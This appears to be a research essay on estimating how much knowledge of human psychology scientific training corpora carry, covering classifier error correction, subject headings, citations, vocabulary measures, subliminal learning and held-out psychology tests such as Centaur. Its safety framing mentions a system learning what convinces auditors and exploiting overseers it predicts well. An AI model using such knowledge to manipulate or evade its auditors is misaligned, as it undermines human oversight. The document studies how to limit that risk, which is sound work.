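| Patients' behaviour | "A third of patients stopped the tablets once they felt better." | How people act on their symptoms |
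| Authors' opinions | "We find the earlier result hard to believe." | What experts doubt and how they persuade |
| Volunteers in methods sections | "Participants received ten dollars and could leave at any time." | A little, repeated in thousands of papers |
| Animal behaviour | "Rats avoided the place where they had received a shock." | Possibly something about fear |

Text about human bodies is easy to rule out, because counting it would raise the score of every field that studies human tissue, whether or not its papers mention what anyone thinks. Text about patients' behaviour clearly counts as human-related. Methods sections are harder to classify. Recruiting and paying volunteers is human behaviour, but the wording hardly varies between papers, and counting these passages would partly measure how often a field runs studies on people.

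Opinions are the hardest case. They appear in papers in every field, so a definition of human-related text that includes them would give even enzyme chemistry a substantial score. But excluding them would leave out knowledge that matters for the argument about audits, because a system that has learned what convinces expert readers has also learned something about what convinces auditors. It seems better to train the classifier on separate categories and report each one on its own, as with psychology gain.

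### Correcting for classifier error

Even with a settled definition, the flagged share is not the true share. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of human-related documents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other documents that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

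Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3 per cent of the papers in one field and 2.5 per cent in another. Correcting for these error rates gives true shares of (0.03 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 1.1 per cent, and (0.025 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 0.6 per cent. The first field therefore has about twice the share of human-related papers, although the flagged shares are similar. Assuming a specificity of 0.97 instead gives a true share of zero for the first field and a negative share for the second. A negative share is impossible, so either the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has affected the count.

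The same mistake has little effect when the classifier flags a large share of papers. If it flags 60 per cent of psychiatry papers, the true share is 65.9 per cent with a specificity of 0.98 and 65.5 per cent with 0.97. The method is therefore weakest for fields such as enzyme chemistry and plant genetics, where false alarms can outnumber correct flags. A developer of a science-only system would also most want to use papers from these fields.

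Researchers could measure specificity more precisely, but they would need many hand-labelled papers. With 1,000 papers that contain nothing human-related, an estimate of 0.98 would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The true share would then be uncertain by about one point, nearly as much as the 1.1 per cent in the example. Reducing the margin of error to 0.3 points would require about 10,000 papers.

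For fields with the smallest shares of human-related papers, checking the flagged papers is more efficient. The true share equals the flagged share times precision, divided by sensitivity, where precision is the proportion of flagged papers that really are human-related. In the example, precision is about 34 per cent. Reading 500 flagged papers would estimate it to within about four percentage points, which puts the true share between roughly 1.0 and 1.3 per cent. Sensitivity remains hard to estimate, because only about one in 850 unflagged papers would be human-related. If sensitivity is the same in every field, an error in it changes the shares but not their order. But it may vary between fields, because a classifier trained on psychology papers could easily miss a remark about what wheat breeders hope to sell.

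Specificity also varies between fields, so using a single figure for all of them would rank the fields incorrectly. Immunologists write about "memory" cells and "naive" cells, and plant scientists write about "stress" caused by drought. A good classifier should learn to ignore such terms, but perhaps not equally well in every field. If 0.5 per cent of papers in each of two fields are human-related and specificity is 0.97 in one and 0.99 in the other, the classifier will flag 3.4 per cent of the first and 1.4 per cent of the second.

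Error rates measured on one collection of text can be badly wrong for another, as the figures in *Deep Ignorance* show. The precision, recall (sensitivity) and accuracy of its keyword list imply a specificity of about 0.46 on one test collection and 0.31 on another. These tests were hard because they included many general biology papers and, in the second collection, web pages that the list had already flagged. The list flagged only 8.42 per cent of the web documents as a whole, so its specificity there must have been at least about 0.91. Combining that 8.42 per cent with the specificity of 0.46 would give an estimated true share of about minus 100 per cent.

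O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the actual training corpora, because labelling enough of the text would have been difficult. They inspected samples and concluded that false alarms were probably common. The removed documents included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. They accepted these errors because they preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, and the resulting models still lost much of the target knowledge with little effect on general ability. Flagging too much text is not acceptable when measuring a field, because every false alarm counts toward the field's score.

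The choice of threshold has a similar effect. On the 89 million documents in the last stage of training, the keyword list alone flagged 9.36 per cent. Adding the classifier with a very low threshold reduced this to 4.96 per cent, and raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02 per cent. With the right error rates for each setting, the correction should give about the same estimate of the true share every time. A researcher could check the error rates by repeating the calculation at several thresholds, and distrust them if the answers differ.

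### Information that has no visible content

The correction removes the classifier's mistakes about what a text contains. It does not test the assumption that a text's visible content determines what a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their own method. Their classifier finds tokens that concern medicine, but they want to remove the tokens that improve a model's medical ability, and some of these may contain no medical knowledge. Three cases from language models show how much a text's content can differ from what a model learns from it.

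The oldest case is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents. Some contained a stray French phrase, such as a speaker saying in French that he was no imbecile. Rathi and Radford recount that the model learned some basic French, which a suitable prompt could bring out. A classifier labelling whole documents by language would have marked these as English and reported almost no French. A token classifier could have found the French because it was visible in the text. The case counts against using document labels, and against assuming that a very small share of text must have a very small effect.

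The second case is harder for any classifier, because no single piece of text contains the information. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between well-known cities and five places with invented names, such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and the distances contained random errors. Each model trained on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, none of which named a hidden city.

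When the researchers then asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average, without any distances in the question and without writing out their reasoning. They could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the hidden city, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

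In another experiment, researchers trained models on the results of individual coin tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90 per cent confidence. Models trained on the 80 per cent coin still gave a higher probability to the 80 per cent answer, and the researchers could use these probabilities to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

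Scientific data could reveal human psychology in the same way. A table from a drug trial might give the number of participants remaining after each month at each dose. No entry mentions discomfort, hope or impatience, but a model could learn from thousands of such tables when people give up on a treatment. A token classifier would probably not flag any of the numbers as human-related.

The result may not extend this far, for several reasons. The researchers built their datasets for the purpose, with a consistent name for each hidden city, whereas real corpora are mixed and full of irrelevant text. The models were also unreliable on harder tasks. In one, they had to identify from inputs and outputs alone which two mathematical functions had produced the data, and they often failed, though they did better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of that time were unlikely to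 manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so newer models may be more capable, although the two could also have differed in design and fine-tuning method.

The models also relied on pretraining for everything about City 50337's food, since the distances gave only the city's location. A model trained only on mathematics and chemistry might learn from the trial tables that numbers fall faster at high doses without connecting this to feeling ill. Hidden information of this kind would therefore depend on the base corpus, as psychology gain does.

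Later work has found that models can draw other conclusions from scattered evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models could describe behaviour they had learned from training data that only demonstrated it. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the data showed to be reliable. A model trained on a scientific corpus might similarly learn whose claims tend to hold up.

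The third case, subliminal learning, comes from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests when the effect occurs. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, fine-tune another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and ask it about its favourite animal. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, although the training data mentions no animals.

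Even a perfect content classifier would give a score of zero here. The signal is in which digits the teacher tends to choose, particularly in the few places where its choice differs from what the student would have predicted. Schrodi and colleagues found that hiding those places during training removed the effect.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on several conditions. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In one test with Alibaba's model Qwen, the student answered "wolf" 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the rate was 1.0 per cent with an add-on of rank 2, 50.4 per cent with rank 32 and 10.3 per cent with rank 512. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. The instructions at the start of the conversation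 also had to match those used in training. Removing them at test time reduced the rank 32 result to 12.9 per cent. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1.

These findings make subliminal learning a weak reason to worry about ordinary scientific papers, because pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights and the people who wrote the papers are not copies of the model. The concern is greater for a field corpus that includes text or simulated data from an AI system closely related to the one being trained. Cloud and colleagues also found strong and consistent effects in models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues could not explain these effects because OpenAI does not disclose its method.

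A related result is closer to real scientific data. Models fine-tuned on bird names from an earlier century sometimes took on the persona of someone living in that century. A classifier would be right not to flag an old checklist of species, since it contains nothing about people. The persona must have come from what the model had already learned about how people of that time wrote and thought. A system pretrained without human text would have had no such persona to adopt.

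## Subject labels, citations and text similarity

A researcher could use subject labels, citations or text similarity to roughly rank the life sciences by how much they reveal about human psychology, without training a classifier. Librarians have labelled millions of biomedical papers by subject, databases record which papers cite which, and ordinary software can compare the wording of texts.

### Subject headings

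The US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, labels papers with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary of topics. A paper typically has about ten headings. MeSH arranges its headings in a tree with 16 main branches, such as organisms, diseases and chemicals, and some headings appear in several places in the tree. The Psychiatry and Psychology branch contains headings for behaviour, mental processes, mental disorders, and activities such as psychotherapy.

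The simplest score for a paper is the share of its headings that belong to this branch:

psychology share = psychology headings / all headings

A field's score is the average share of psychology headings across its papers. Suppose a field has three papers, with 0 psychology headings out of 10, 2 out of 8, and 6 out of 12. Their shares are 0, 25 and 50 per cent, so the field scores 25 per cent. Counting the papers that have any psychology heading would give 67 per cent, but it would treat papers that only touch on psychology the same as papers about it.

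No published study appears to have computed this score across the life sciences. The nearest work comes from research on how laboratory findings reach medicine. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used MeSH headings to sort 20 million PubMed papers by whether they concerned humans, animals, or cells and molecules. The animal group includes plants and all other complex organisms except humans, and the cell group includes bacteria and viruses. Each group is assigned a corner of a triangle. A paper with headings from one group is placed at that corner, a paper with headings from two groups is placed halfway between them, and a paper with headings from all three is placed in the centre. A field's position is the average of its papers' positions.

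Weber also gives each field an index that runs from −0.5, for no human headings, to 1, for only human headings. The index equals 1.5 × human share − 0.5. A paper's human share is 0 if it has no human headings, and otherwise 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether it belongs to one, two or three groups. Botany scores −0.46, a human share of about 3 per cent. Allergy and immunology scores 0.02, or about 35 per cent, and nursing scores 0.98, or about 99 per cent.

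These values match the intuitive order, but a field can be close to the human corner of the triangle without being about psychology. General surgery, which is mostly about bodies, also lies close to it. Weber counted only the heading Humans and the branch for kinds of person as human, so psychology headings had no effect on a paper's position. About 58 per cent of the papers had at least one human heading. The method left 19 per cent of papers unclassified. A third of these had no headings yet, but many of the others were in social science and the history of medicine, where human motives are often the subject.

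Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, refined the triangle by counting headings fractionally. Weber's rule places a paper with one human and three animal headings halfway between the two corners, along with a paper with five human and three animal headings. Fractional counting gives the first paper a human share of 25 per cent and the second 62.5 per cent. Hutchins and colleagues tested both methods on research on human embryonic kidney cells and research on mice engineered to resemble humans in some respect, two topics that could easily mislead a program that looks for the word "human". Fractional counting agreed better with the judgement of human curators.

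This check gives some support for counting headings, but it compared average positions for groups of just over 50 papers, and the curators were not judging psychology. Fractional counting also introduces a distortion, because the branch for kinds of person includes age groups. A drug trial that recruits people of different ages might get four human headings (Humans, Adult, Middle Aged and Aged).

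Hutchins and colleagues suggest that behavioural and social scientists could build similar scores from other branches of MeSH, including the one for behaviour. A psychology score built this way would need adjustments for two kinds of heading. The psychology branch includes headings for animal behaviour, so a researcher should separately report papers that also have the heading Humans. It also includes the names of mental disorders, so a study of how an antipsychotic drug binds to a receptor could have the heading Schizophrenia without describing anyone's thoughts.

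Even an adjusted score would, like other document labels, miss a single paragraph on shoppers' tastes in a wheat genetics paper. Headings also exist only for papers the library has indexed, not for raw datasets. Weber found that indexing took at least a year in most cases.

### Citations

A reference list can reveal borrowing that the subject headings omit. Researchers who map science often use co-citation, which links two papers or journals whenever a third source cites both. In *Mapping the backbone of science*, Boyack, Klavans and Börner (2005) mapped the natural and social sciences using over a million documents from 7,121 journals, and tested eight measures of similarity between the journals.

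In a 2007 *Presidential Column* for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist John Cacioppo used their map to argue that psychology is one of seven "hub sciences", along with mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth sciences, medicine and the social sciences. Haslam and Baes (2023), in *Science of mind and behaviour or allied health profession*, summarise a later map by Klavans and Boyack, in which psychology lies between social science and neuroscience and has weaker links to the health sciences and medical specialities. On this map, neuroscience is the life science closest to psychology, and fields such as immunology are probably further away. The summary does not separate immunology from infectious disease, and their relative position is the most doubtful part of the intuitive order.

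A field can have many links to other fields without being close to psychology. Boyack and colleagues found that biochemistry was the most interdisciplinary discipline, yet enzyme chemistry, a part of biochemistry, is at the bottom of the intuitive order. Arroyo-Machado, Torres-Salinas and colleagues (2020), in *Science through Wikipedia*, studied which journals Wikipedia articles cite together. For life-science journals, 69 per cent of these links led to journals in other areas, compared with 46 to 52 per cent for the health, physical and social sciences. A citation score should therefore count only links to psychology, and compare them with the number expected from the size of the psychology literature.

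Direction matters too, and co-citation ignores it. An immunologist who cites a study of stress usually writes at least a clause about stress, which a model can then learn from. If a psychologist cites an immunology paper, the text of the immunology paper stays the same. Weber measured how many citation steps it takes before a paper purely about humans cites a given paper, directly or through others. The average was 1.1 steps for nursing, 2.3 for immunology and 3.9 for botany. These distances describe who uses a field's results. To estimate entanglement, a researcher would follow the references the other way and compute:

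reference share = references to psychology journals / all references

PubMed's citation records are incomplete because they come from PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers. When Weber studied it, the archive held 4.9 per cent of the purely human papers and 17.1 per cent of the purely cellular ones. He corrected for this by giving more weight to citations from the types of paper that the archive covers poorly. For papers by Harvard staff, his corrected counts gave ratios between categories similar to those from Web of Science, a larger commercial database. Missing records affect a reference share less because it is a proportion, but the share would still be wrong if archived papers cite psychology more or less often than other papers in their field.

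There is some evidence that links between papers carry information that subject labels do not. Hutchins and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a paper. Its F1 score was 0.08 when it used only the paper's human, animal and cell headings. Adding the paper's disease, drug and treatment headings raised the score to 0.36, and adding its citation rate and the headings of the papers that cited it raised it to 0.68. The program was predicting citations, so this result doesn't directly show what a model would learn from the text.

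The main weakness of a reference share is that it counts all citations equally, even those a paper barely relies on. A paper that cites a survey in its opening sentence to show that anxiety is common adds one citation to psychology, and so does a paper that bases its experiment on a theory of how anxious people make decisions. Counting how often a paper cites each source, and in which sections, would help to distinguish these cases.

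It is also not uncommon for maps of science to disagree, according to *Science mapping*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). One reason is that journals cover several subjects. Klavans and Boyack observed that the same journal may occupy different positions in different contexts (cited in Leydesdorff and Rafols, 2009). Counting the references of individual papers avoids having to place a whole journal, but someone must still decide which journals count as psychology.

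### Similar abstracts

Text can be compared directly, without labels or references. González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) mapped 21 million English abstracts from PubMed in *The landscape of biomedical research*. They used PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, to turn each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that abstracts with similar content have similar lists. They then reduced each list to a point on a flat map. Psychology merges into psychiatry on the map, and neuroscience forms two main clusters, one molecular and cellular, the other behavioural and cognitive.

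The same study contains a score that could be used to rank fields. For each neuroscience paper, González-Márquez and colleagues found the abstracts most similar to it and counted how many came from another discipline. Neuroscience's overlap with psychology and psychiatry has grown since the 1970s, particularly after the 1990s, while its overlap with physiology and pharmacology has shrunk. A field's score would therefore depend on the years the corpus covers. The lists of numbers are public, so anyone could repeat the calculation for immunology or plant genetics.

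The labels in this study are crude. A paper counts as psychology only if its journal has "psychology" in the title, which excludes the journal *Psychological Science*, and only 34 per cent of papers received any of the 38 labels. The numerical lists capture subject matter fairly well. Guessing a paper's label from its ten nearest neighbours was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent by chance. A ranking should use the lists because the flat map is much less reliable at close range. Only 6 per cent of the nearest neighbours on the map are also nearest neighbours in the full lists.

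Text similarity can miss psychological content in papers on Covid-19. These papers range from vaccines to mental health, yet 59 per cent of them fall in a single cluster, and about 81 per cent of their nearest neighbours in the full lists are other Covid papers. An abstract on loneliness during lockdown may therefore be matched mainly on the disease and have few neighbours labelled as psychology, so infectious disease could score too low.

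### Shared vocabulary

Similarity between abstracts does not show what a model would learn from them. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested a simpler comparison against the scores of trained models. They count how often each word appears in a training corpus and in a test, and calculate:

word surprise = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. The result measures, in bits, how improbable the test's words are on average under a crude model that uses only how common each word is in the corpus. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the test adds 0.10 bits if it occurs once per thousand words in the corpus, and 0.20 bits if it occurs once per million. Lower values mean closer vocabularies.

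Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on general web corpora and gave them ten standard tests. On every test, models tended to score better when the vocabulary of their training corpus was closer to the test's, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The table shows results for the largest models, with 3.36 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations.

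| Training corpus | ARC-Easy word surprise | ARC-Easy score (%) | Social IQA word surprise | Social IQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.62 | 42.0 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.16 | 42.7 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.32 | 42.3 |

The gap in word surprise between the best and worst corpus is about 0.46 bits on both tests, but it corresponds to a 12.9-point difference in score on the science questions and only a 0.7-point difference on the social questions. The smaller difference could be due to chance, because some of the smallest models that Kim and colleagues trained on different random samples of FineWeb-Edu differed by more than a point on Social IQA. Vocabulary therefore predicted very little on Social IQA, the test closest to psychology. Guessing would score 33 per cent on that test, and the models may have been too small for their training data to make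 much difference.

Corpora also differ in quality and genre, so Kim and colleagues compared documents within the same corpus. They ranked the documents by how much each improved the match with the vocabulary of seven tests, then trained new models on the top fifth. Scores on those tests rose by roughly 14 points for each one-bit reduction in surprise in one corpus and 8 in another. In one comparison the gain was 4.1 points, of which 3.4 remained after they removed documents containing text from the tests. Scores on four other tests, including Social IQA, showed no consistent trend. This is good evidence that matching a test's vocabulary can raise scores on it, but Social IQA was not one of the seven tests, so how matching would affect social understanding is unknown.

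A text can use the vocabulary of psychology without containing much knowledge of the subject. Shuffling all the words in a psychology textbook would not change its word surprise, but a model could learn almost nothing about people from the shuffled text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out syntax and the way facts occur together, and it failed to order corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

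Applying the measure to scientific fields would also take it beyond the conditions Kim and colleagues studied. Their web corpora contained nearly all the words in the tests and differed mainly in how often those words appeared. A corpus of enzyme papers might lack many of the words in a social test. The formula gives infinite surprise for a missing word, so Kim and colleagues assign each one a count of one. This hardly affects the result when a few words are missing but could determine it when many are. The values are also comparable only within a single test, so a ranking would have to use the same psychology test for every field.

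### A case where the measures disagree

These scores could differ widely for gut microbiology. Most of the field concerns bacteria, but some researchers study whether gut bacteria affect mood, and others mention this possible link to explain why their work matters. The example below compares gut microbiology with infectious disease, using invented numbers.

Gut microbiology and infectious disease each have 1,000 papers, and each paper has 10 headings and 50 references. In gut microbiology, 80 papers study mood, and each has two psychology headings and cites 15 psychology papers. The other 920 have no psychology headings, but each cites two psychology papers in its introduction. In infectious disease, 200 papers study behaviour such as vaccine refusal. Each has two psychology headings but cites only five psychology papers, because most of its sources are in public health. The other 800 have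 no psychology headings and cite no psychology papers. Each of the 80 mood papers and 200 behaviour papers has one psychology paper among its ten most similar abstracts.

| Measure | Gut microbiology | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology share of headings | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Psychology share of references | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Psychology share of similar abstracts | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Infectious disease scores two and a half times as high as gut microbiology on headings and on similar abstracts, but gut microbiology scores three times as high as infectious disease on references. A developer who set a limit of 3 per cent would exclude a different field depending on the measure.

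The 920 introductions account for most of the disagreement. They contain 1,840 of gut microbiology's 3,040 references to psychology, but they probably repeat much the same sentence about bacteria and mood, and a model would learn little from it after the first few repetitions. Without them, the field's reference share falls to 2.4 per cent, close to that of infectious disease. A researcher could test this explanation by reading a few hundred of the citing sentences. The remaining 80 papers are harder to judge because they might contain detailed accounts of how patients feel or only average scores from a depression questionnaire. Both kinds of paper could have the same headings and references and similar abstracts, so deciding how much weight to give each measure in a ranking requires evidence from models trained on the papers.

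## Testing trained models on held-out psychology tasks

Measuring psychology gain requires a held-out task, a test the model has not trained on. Several large ones have appeared since 2024. Their builders mostly wanted to know whether language models can stand in for human participants, but the same tests could measure what a model has learned about people from a psychiatry or plant genetics dataset.

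### Predicting choices in the laboratory

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as a plain-English transcript of the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The transcript might describe a tree as very leafy with few branches, then record that the participant pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points. A model reads the transcript up to each choice and predicts the next key press.

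*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses from hundreds of experiments. It includes studies of children and comparisons between countries, and its tasks vary more. In one, participants decide whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are real words.

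Both datasets test knowledge of individual choices, but mostly in artificial situations such as gambles, memory tests and simple learning games. They reveal little about what persuades people or what they approve of, which matters most for the argument about audits.

### Groups, surveys and false beliefs

Social science experiments usually compare groups. One group might read a story about a workplace negotiation while another reads a slightly different version, and the result is the difference between their average answers. Researchers often report it as Cohen's d, which is that difference divided by the spread of individual answers.

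Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model, Chiron, partly on 63 such studies. Few researchers publish individual answers, so the team generated virtual respondents whose answers matched each study's published averages and spreads. They then tested Chiron on 15 other studies, where it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5 per cent of 42 comparisons. Its average error in d was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the leading general-purpose models.

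Those larger errors arise partly because d divides the difference between groups by the spread of individual answers. Suppose two groups differ by half a point and individual answers have a spread of one point, so that d is 0.5. A model that predicts the half-point difference exactly, but gives its simulated respondents a spread of only 0.1, produces a d of 5. Ye and colleagues note that general-purpose models tend to make simulated people too alike. Also scoring the difference in its original units would therefore help show whether a field corpus taught a model about group averages.

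Chiron also predicts individual people's answers. Given some of a person's questionnaire answers, essays or online posts, it chose the person's withheld answer correctly 50.4 per cent of the time across 29 kinds of data, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for the general-purpose models.

False-belief stories test whether a model can track what someone else believes. A character puts a book in a box, and a second character moves it to a basket. The first character should look in the basket if they saw the move, and in the box if they were out of the room. The model completes a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the", and the researcher checks which location the model assigns the higher probability. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 such scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character saw the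 move, which location the story mentions first, and whether the last sentence refers to a belief ("John thinks") or only to an action ("John looks").

| Test | What the model predicts | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 and Psych-201 | A participant's next response | Choices of individuals |
| Social-science experiments | How group averages differ | Average behaviour of groups |
| Surveys and personal writing | A person's withheld answers | Choices of individuals |
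| False-belief stories | Where a character will look | Beliefs and intentions |

### Scoring a response

To score a model, the researcher gives it everything that came before each response and computes the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. The score is the average surprise over all responses. Suppose a participant makes three two-way choices, to which a model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The surprises are 0.32, 1 and 2 bits, and the average is 1.11 bits. Guessing with a coin flip would have scored 1 bit, so the model did worse than guessing, mainly because it gave a probability of 0.75 to the option the participant didn't choose on the third choice. Published scores are often in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

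A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing among k options gives a log loss of log₂ k bits. A stricter baseline always gives the most common answer. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 language models on stories in which a character may have said something tactless, and the best model did worse than this baseline. For laboratory tasks, trained models can also be compared with psychologists' models of particular kinds of behaviour, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains against losses.

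People do not always answer the same question in the same way, so even a perfect model could not predict every response with certainty. Researchers call this limit on prediction the noise ceiling. The limit is a ceiling on accuracy, but a minimum for surprise, which measures how improbable the responses were under the model.

One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask people the same questions twice. Suppose participants answer a set of two-option questions and give the same answer both times in 82 per cent of cases. If each person gives their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, the chance of agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.82 when p is 0.9. The lowest average surprise a model could achieve is then 0.47 bits, by assigning probability 0.9 to each person's usual answer. Assigning equal probability to both options gives one bit, so only 0.53 bits are predictable,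 and a model that scores 0.80 bits has captured about 38 per cent of them. This calculation assumes that people are equally unsure about every question. If they are more certain about some than others, the minimum is lower. People who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* instead estimates the ceiling by comparing models. After fine-tuning on Psych-101, eight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters scored within about 0.04 bits of each other when predicting new participants. Size apparently no longer limited them, and the remaining prediction error may be noise in people's answers. But the researchers acknowledge that their training method could have caused the limit. Repeated answers from the same people would help to distinguish the two explanations.

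The ceiling cancels out when a researcher subtracts one model's surprise from another's on the same test, but it matters when the researcher compares gains across tests. A gain of 0.03 bits is a tenth of what a model could learn on a test with 0.3 predictable bits, and half of what it could learn on a test with 0.06.

### The dispute over Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment. The training loss included only the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions. The table shows its average surprisal on new data, converted to bits.

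| Test | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' models | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Familiar game with a third option | 0.89 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 2.77 | – | 2.38 |

Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which was deliberately left out of Psych-101.

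Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the responses rather than understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks Centaur predicted best and changed the transcripts in three ways: removing the instructions, replacing them with an instruction to always answer J, and removing everything except the participant's past choices. Each change made Centaur's predictions worse, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two of the four when it saw only past choices.

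The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it may seem. The transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should conclude that this person was not following the order. The result from giving the model only past choices is harder to dismiss. Liu and Ding suggest that a tendency to repeat or alternate responses could give a model enough information to predict later ones.

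*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* repeats this kind of test on 27 experiments, using smaller models than Centaur that were trained in a similar way. The researchers measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information. Removing the instructions left 84 per cent of the advantage. Replacing the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" left −12 per cent, and keeping only the past choices left −26 per cent. On average, the models did worse than guessing without the details of what the participant had seen.

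A negative figure means a model did worse than guessing. If a model only lacked information and its probabilities reflected this, it would rate every option equally likely and score zero. The models must therefore have made confident mistakes, probably because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in their training data. The experiment shows that the models depend on the content of the trials, but it may overstate how much.

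The same researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants see three objects and pick the odd one out, so the order of previous trios should not matter, and shuffling them barely changed the predictions. In another, participants choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer, so order should matter, and shuffling did change the predictions. On the whole, the evidence suggests that these models use the task, although on some tasks they can predict fairly well from past choices alone.

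Predicting the next response is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur struggled to generate human-like behaviour even on tasks from its training data. One was the horizon task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in that task. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, a model designed for the test predicted people's responses better than Centaur did.

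Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour and not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. The lack of a mechanism is not a serious objection for a safety ranking, because a system that predicts its overseers accurately could exploit them whether or not it represents how their minds work.

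Their point about regularity is more troublesome. A model scores better on Psych-101 by continuing patterns in a participant's responses, a skill it might learn from any orderly data, including tables of enzyme reaction rates. A researcher could limit the problem by separately scoring each participant's first few responses, when there is little pattern to continue. Facts about the participant would not make up for the missing responses. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education to the Psych-201 transcripts, the predictions hardly changed.

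### Size, training volume and post-training

All the studies in this section used general-purpose language models, not models trained only on scientific text. But they give some idea of what a science-only model would need in order to show any knowledge of people.

Trott and colleagues gave their false-belief stories to 41 open-weight models. Only 14 reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the object move. The average model was right 56.4 per cent of the time and the best 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

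Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of models saved at different points in pretraining and found that size and training volume were both necessary. The Pythia models, which had seen about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not benefit from the extra text. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training.

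A low score from a science-only model is hard to interpret. Scientific papers are far scarcer than web pages, so the model might fail because it was trained on too little text rather than because the papers reveal little about psychology. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a second model of the same size, trained on the same amount of ordinary text. If both failed, the researcher would learn nothing about how much the papers reveal.

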